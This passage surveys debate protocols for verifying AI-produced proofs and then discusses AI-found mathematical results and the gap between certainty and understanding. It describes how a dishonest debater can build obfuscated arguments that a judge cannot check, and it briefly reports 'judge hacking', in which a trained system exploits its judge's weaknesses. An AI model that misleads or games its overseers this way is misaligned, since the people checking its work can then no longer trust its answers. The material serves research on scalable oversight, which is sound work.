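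As stated, the example needs a small repair. RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above it, so the second claim must be false if X is below the square root, and the first must be false if X is above it. Limiting both claims to numbers up to the square root restores the difficulty, because exactly one prime factor lies in that range and nobody knows where.

Narrowing that range to a single number, which the judge can test by division, takes about 1,024 halvings. An honest debater who guesses at every halving has about a 1 in 2^1024 chance of reaching the factor. After any wrong guess, the dishonest debater is defending a true statement and wins.

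The dishonest debater can also use the honest debater's reply against them and say that the proof about the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere. If both arguments go into ever more detail, the judge sees the same pattern in each. One debater says that a small claim is correct, and the other says that it has a slight chance of being wrong. All of these claims are correct in the honest argument, and almost all are correct in the dishonest one. The judge can tell the arguments apart only by checking a great many steps.

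Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The lack of a known mistake would then support the honest argument, but the lack of a known factor would not support the dishonest one. A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check the entire honest argument. For primality testing this is feasible, since Fermat's little theorem has a short proof and the test takes about 2,000 squarings. Barnes and Christiano say that a judge who can check everything doesn't need a debate.

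### When neither debater can find the flaw

An **obfuscated argument** is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the few wrong steps. In Barnes and Christiano's example from logic, a debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

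The idea came from experiments in which people debated physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't solve the problems themselves. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. They based this judgement on their own trials and had not measured a failure rate or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

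Honest arguments could also be long and depend on many separate steps. The researchers wrote out two such arguments, and less than half of each contained about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was whether it was 96% or almost 100% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement the researchers considered probably unreasonable.

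They had hoped that debate would let a judge trust conclusions whose justification was too long to write down. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class **MA**, named after Merlin, the prover, and Arthur, the checker. A yes-or-no problem belongs to MA if Merlin can support every "yes" with a single message of polynomial length, which Arthur checks in polynomial time using random numbers. NP is the special case in which Arthur uses no randomness. Merlin's message is a certificate, so debate in this setting can establish only what a certificate could.

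### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that limit and make debate as efficient as possible within it. The first debater writes out a complete computation, the second points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, an honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions that need human judgement does not grow with T.

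This protocol handles the primality case. The honest debater can write out the test of RSA-2048, while the dishonest one would have to write out a search through about 10^308 possible factors. The protocol would also have worked for the two early runs for F_24 whose residues differed. The two sides could have found the last residue on which they agreed, and a judge could have settled the dispute by doing the next squaring.

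The protocol helps little if a system reaches its answer by a short route and a version that people can follow is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) models this situation with two oracles, one for human judgement and one for what the AI system knows. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps that rely on the system's knowledge, and a person needs 1,000 simpler steps to follow each of them. The full version has a million steps, but if the debaters expand only the disputed step, they write about 2,000.

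The saving depends on the critic knowing which step to dispute. In the RSA example, the first debater can divide the possible factors into intervals and write "no factor here" beside each one, even though its honest answer each time would be "I don't know." Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the critic could expose this bluff by multiplying two primes known only to itself and asking a fresh copy of the first debater which intervals contain the product's factors.

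For RSA-2048 this looks promising, but the copy could answer "I don't know." The critic would then have to show that the two problems are equally hard. For some puzzles based on hash functions, the critic cannot even construct an example with a known solution. In the discussion below the post, someone replying on the authors' behalf conceded that they did not know how to make the protocol work.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

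*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the false step. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then picks one of them and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and more points for larger errors. Human judgement decides the last round.

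For RSA-2048, the estimator can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. A prover who doesn't know the factor can't tell which estimate is too low, so they gain almost nothing by choosing either half. The false claim fails even though nobody has found a factor.

The paper proves that for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average reward for wrong answers low. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so it shows that training would favour correct answers, but not that the judge gets every answer right.

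An honest prover can count on winning only if the argument is **stable**. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is always at most ρε. If a conclusion follows the majority of studies, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If a proof depends on all 99 of its steps, ρ is 99, so even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails can be as high as 99%.

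This is a serious restriction for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. The protocol may reject a correct proof because it cannot distinguish that proof from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on every part. They suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs as certificates for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

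The proof of their own main theorem also needed a correction, because the first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

### Why proofs are hard to spot-check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Her opponent, Bob, calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to mistakes in these answers. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that claim.

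If Alice's original claim is false, Bob picks another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which claims are false. After d rounds, he has caught her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this bound is 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose her.

Now suppose each claim depends on 99 smaller ones, all of which must be true. After three rounds, the probability falls to 1 in 970,299, the same as if Bob picked one of the 970,299 final claims at random. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the critic and judge can learn about the final claims only by asking an oracle. Under that restriction, debate saves no work compared with reading the whole proof when every step matters.

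The honest argument about RSA-2048 is also of this kind, since one wrong squaring spoils the result, but it is short. Eleven rounds of halving take the debaters from about 2,000 squarings to one. Eleven halvings of the dishonest argument still leave about 10^305 possible factors, and the judge cannot confirm that none of them divides the number. A limit on rounds therefore favours the honest debater. For a long mathematical proof that only an AI system can follow, the honest argument may also be too long for the limit.

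A proof of exponentiation avoids the limit because its claims are about numbers, and the checker can use algebra to merge two of them into one without anyone having to know which half is false. No comparable method is known for merging two paragraphs of a written proof.

Chen and colleagues show that a checker sometimes doesn't need a second debater. One of their protocols works if the result would stay the same even when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers were wrong, and the checker then needs on the order of 1/ε questions. Most written proofs lack this robustness. Goldreich describes a redundant proof format that provides something similar and lets a checker read only three bits, but a proof must be fully formal before it can be converted to that format.

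### Training with a critic or a checker

Experiments with language models give debate some support. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debate helped some weaker judges assess other models' answers more accurately. They add that the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical reasoning, used something like debate in training, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism. The title of a July 2026 research update reports both "Proposal Accuracy uplift" and "Judge Hacking" from training on debate games. In judge hacking, a system learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

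Another approach is to keep the checker fixed and train only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves to a checking program that the answer is right. People write the checking program and prove that it is sound. The program tests each answer separately, so a user no longer has to rely on the model's average record.

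Their first training method has the model imitate exchanges that the checker accepted. In the second, the model generates its own exchanges and learns from the ones the checker accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which the first can produce. Since 2024, developers have widely used methods closely related to the second to train language models.

As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. Each proof needs only two extra numbers. To show that the greatest common divisor of 57 and 42 is 3, for example, a prover can supply 3 and −4. The checker confirms that 3 divides both numbers and that 3 · 57 − 4 · 42 = 3. Any common divisor of 57 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 3, so none can be larger than 3. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports a success rate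 of 96% when the training examples also included intermediate steps. The checker rejected the proof in the other 4% of cases, so a user would know not to rely on those answers.

Amit and colleagues also suggest training a model to produce primes with certificates. One can avoid factoring p − 1 for each prime p by multiplying some small primes together, adding 1, and testing whether the result is prime. Each success gives a prime along with the factors that Pratt's certificate needs.

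Each of these examples has a checking program designed for one kind of question. Theorems in research mathematics vary too much for that, and the closest thing to a general checker is the kernel of a proof assistant. To use it, a model would have to write formal proofs of its answers.

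## What is missing when a result is certain but unexplained?

Pépin's test of F_5 = 2^32 + 1 ends with the residue 10,324,303. If F_5 were prime, the residue would be 4,294,967,296, so F_5 is composite. Dividing F_5 by 641 proves the same thing in one step, because the division leaves no remainder. But someone who has done the division still doesn't know why 641 divides 2^32 + 1.

The reason is that 641 equals both 5·2^7 + 1 and 5^4 + 2^4. Modulo 641, this gives:

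1. 5·2^7 ≡ −1, from the first equation.
2. 5^4·2^28 ≡ 1, after raising both sides to the fourth power.
3. −2^32 ≡ 1, after replacing 5^4 with −2^4, as the second equation allows.

So 641 divides 2^32 + 1. The same steps show that any prime p equal to both a·2^b + 1 and a^c + 2^d, with c even, divides 2^(bc+d) + 1. For example, 13 = 3·2^2 + 1 = 3^2 + 2^2 divides 2^6 + 1 = 65, and 41 = 5·2^3 + 1 = 5^2 + 2^4 divides 2^10 + 1 = 1,025.

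The argument does not work for F_6, whose smallest prime factor is 274,177 = 1,071·2^8 + 1. In this case a is at least 1,071, and 1,071² is larger than 274,177, so the second equation cannot hold. This prime must divide F_6 for some other reason.

Conrad uses Lucas's condition on the factors of Fermat numbers to find 641, a factor of F_5, on the second try. The condition explains only why 641 is worth trying, since the first candidate, 257, also meets it but does not divide F_5. So even for a number this small, a witness such as 641 proves that the number is composite without explaining why.

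### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI system found a witness that was easy to check but hard to explain. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is computed from its partial derivatives, and the map is invertible near every point where the determinant is nonzero. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant always has a polynomial inverse.

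On 19 July Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample for n = 3 on the social network X. He had found it with Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. If we write u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check the three points by hand in a few minutes, and a computer algebra program can compute the determinant almost instantly. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated 20 July, checks the example in the proof assistant Isabelle.

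None of these checks shows why such a map exists. The three polynomials have degree at most 7, so the determinant could have degree 18 and 1,329 terms besides the constant, yet all of those terms cancel. Three general polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients in total. The mathematician Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map. He set out an explanation on his blog on 21 July in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

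Tao's explanation starts with multiplication. Multiplying a linear expression L = as + bt by a quadratic expression Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can play the part of L while the other two form Q, so three pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. (Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes this freedom with an extra equation, which also ensures that L and Q never share a root.)

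If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly. Because L and Q share no root, we can still tell which root belongs to L. Multiplication is therefore one-to-one near each pair but three-to-one overall, as a counterexample must be.

Alpöge's map is this multiplication in different coordinates, with L = xs + (1 + xy)t. At the three points above, L is t, s − t/2 and −s − t/2. Apart from a sign, these are the three factors of t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), so the three points are the three ways to split one cubic.

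One step is still not fully explained. Tao considers only pairs in whose product the coefficient of s²t is 1. These pairs form a three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space, and the argument needs a polynomial change of coordinates that turns this set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that one exists, but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this "miracle".

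Other mathematicians could build on the explanations. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* by Gao (2026) starts from David Speyer's geometric account, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao extends this idea to maps that send as many typical points as one likes to the same place. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026) gives a criterion for when the construction works. AI can also help with the explanation as well as the witness. The same paper credits Andy Jiang with a first geometric reading, found with AI and posted a day after the counterexample.

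### Must a proof be intelligible?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that certainty alone does not solve a mathematical problem. In their view, a real solution needs both a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use for further work. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

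Their essay *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* also argues that a proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, because they can in principle check it themselves. This is close to Easwaran's idea of transferability. This argument about trust is not a strong one against Alpöge's proof, because anyone can run a checker on it. Their argument about ideas is stronger, because running a checker doesn't supply ideas.

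De Toffoli and Duede do not think ideas are enough either. They recall William Thurston's theorem about three-dimensional spaces, a major insight whose proofs were incomplete. Two critics wrote in 1993 that such a result could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Masullo's human-written draft on the Riemann hypothesis may be a more recent example. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that several readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft about eight hours after it appeared.

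Thomas Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". His original proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, was long and relied on computer calculations, and referees could not fully check it. The later formal proof took about 20 work-years. De Toffoli and Duede cite that project with approval, so they and Hales agree that certainty is worth a great deal of effort, but they differ over how much has been achieved once a result is certain.

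The Lean and Mathlib communities treat certifying a proof and explaining it as separate tasks. In their statement, they certify the Riemann proof and then look forward to work that "will help explain the new ideas in this proof".

An early certificate could make an explanation less likely. On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so in his view the answer would change little in practice. Much of its value would lie in the methods people developed while looking for it, and fewer people may want to develop those methods once the answer is known.

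Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they have received for proving open problems. That would restore some of the incentive. Some AI results have also encouraged further work. Avigad and colleagues cite OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about equal distances between points in the plane, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function. They write that both results contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians built on them.

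### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer checked in more than a thousand hours.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through the whole argument, and nobody could go through the computer's part of this one. Accepting the theorem therefore meant relying partly on empirical evidence that the computer had worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who called the theorem proved had changed what they meant by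 proof.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about a Martian genius called Simon. Simon first publishes proofs that other Martians can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although he granted that people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

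Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check proofs, not what a proof is. On this view, computers only let people check more proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that mathematicians had always relied on empirical evidence when they trusted a calculation. The early tests of Fermat numbers support them. Anyone who accepted in 1905 that F_7 was composite, without repeating Morehead's 127 squarings, trusted that he had done them carefully.

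Accepting an AI system's bare answer is much like the Martians accepting a result because "Simon says". They could check a formal proof without trusting Simon. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which removed most of the remaining doubt. But there is still no proof that a person can survey, and many people want one. Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the earlier computer proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem and came from a desire for human understanding.

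### What people wanted from F_24 and from the Riemann hypothesis

In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, Goldreich distinguishes between using a proof to convince people that a claim is true and using it to help them understand the claim. He makes a special case of mundane claims and of claims that people use only as tools. The claim that F_24 is composite is mundane, because F_24 was already very unlikely to be prime and no important theorem depended on the answer.

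The test of F_24 relies on Pépin's theorem, which has a proof of about a page that explains why a wrong residue rules out a prime. Nobody can follow the long calculation that produced the residue, and its outcome may have no reason beyond the arithmetic itself. Mathematicians know that they still lack a factor of F_24. If someone finds one, a single division will confirm it, as happened with F_7 and F_8 decades after their tests.

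Mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly for the ideas it would bring. Most of them already believe the hypothesis, and computers have confirmed it for more than ten trillion zeros. Work on André Weil's version of the hypothesis, for equations over finite number systems, has already produced such ideas. To prove it and Weil's related conjectures, Alexander Grothendieck and others rebuilt much of algebraic geometry, and Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974. Number theorists have used the tools they developed ever since.

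The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves more unexplained than the residue of F_24 does, because the steps that nobody has fully understood are the mathematical argument itself. A factor would supply what is missing for F_24, but no single object would do that for the proof. An explanation will probably consist of many separate insights, and people may disagree about whether it is complete.

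### Using a theorem that nobody can explain

Philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is, as an essay in Boston Review points out. One account it mentions ties understanding to abilities, such as carrying out a certain kind of reasoning. On that account, one can ask what people can do with a theorem before anyone can explain it.

People can cite and apply a result that is certain but unexplained. Volunteers have already used Alpöge's theorem to derive Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the bound is about 39,877. The inequality fails for 5,040, where the sum is 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. Anyone can now rely on the inequality for a number with a million digits without having read the proof.

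A result that is certain but unexplained can also remove a hypothesis from other theorems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved many results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These results now hold without the condition, and their proofs don't need to be rewritten. In Lean, such a result is a function that takes a proof of the hypothesis as an input, and that input is now available. Miller's primality test is also now unconditional.

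For these purposes, the theorem is as useful as one with an elegant two-page proof. The lack of an explanation matters when people want to go beyond what the theorem states. Alpöge expects his method to also prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which covers the zeta functions of more general number systems. The certificate doesn't help anyone judge whether he is right. A checker can accept or reject a finished proof of the extended statement, but it cannot determine from the existing proof whether the same ideas would be enough.

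Judging where a method stops working is just as hard. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but with zeros away from the expected line. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore use some property that the zeta function has and this function lacks, such as its formula as a product over the primes. Identifying the step that uses this property requires understanding the proof, not just knowing that a kernel accepted it.

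A formal proof does allow some experiments. A program can list the earlier results that a theorem uses, though the list may be misleading because a proof can use a strong result where a weaker one would do. A program can also remove an assumption and report which steps no longer compile. This can show where the assumption matters, but a person still has to work out why.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

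Alpöge's release gave readers little help, since only one of its more than 175,000 files contains comments, according to Jay. The prose version that Alpöge withheld would not have helped much either. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its real length as 60,000 pages.

Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools this argument needs, and Jay reports that many of them belong to established theories that Lean's library lacked. An explanation for specialists could cite these theories instead of developing them again.

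Sernau's rewrite also has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact edition. It has a clearer structure, extensive documentation and guides to make the proof easier for people to follow.

Rubinstein is writing an explanation in prose with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. His draft guide grew by about 100 pages in a day. In it he covers only the zeta function and tries to use the language of classical number theory. The guide centres on an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from this bound, works through the simplest case of the construction in full, and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. The bound still rests on the thirteen statements that the guide does not prove, so a reader cannot yet see why the bound is true.

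On the day of Alpöge's release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A result about the flow of fluids without friction came first, because it had a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version. The Riemann proof came last. From a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large web of connections between number theory and other parts of mathematics. He expected people to need some time to digest it, but thought it would help that mathematicians could ask a human author about it. According to Torres, Aaronson expects this to take years.

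Mathematicians have begun to explain the proof to one another in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Thorne talk about it.
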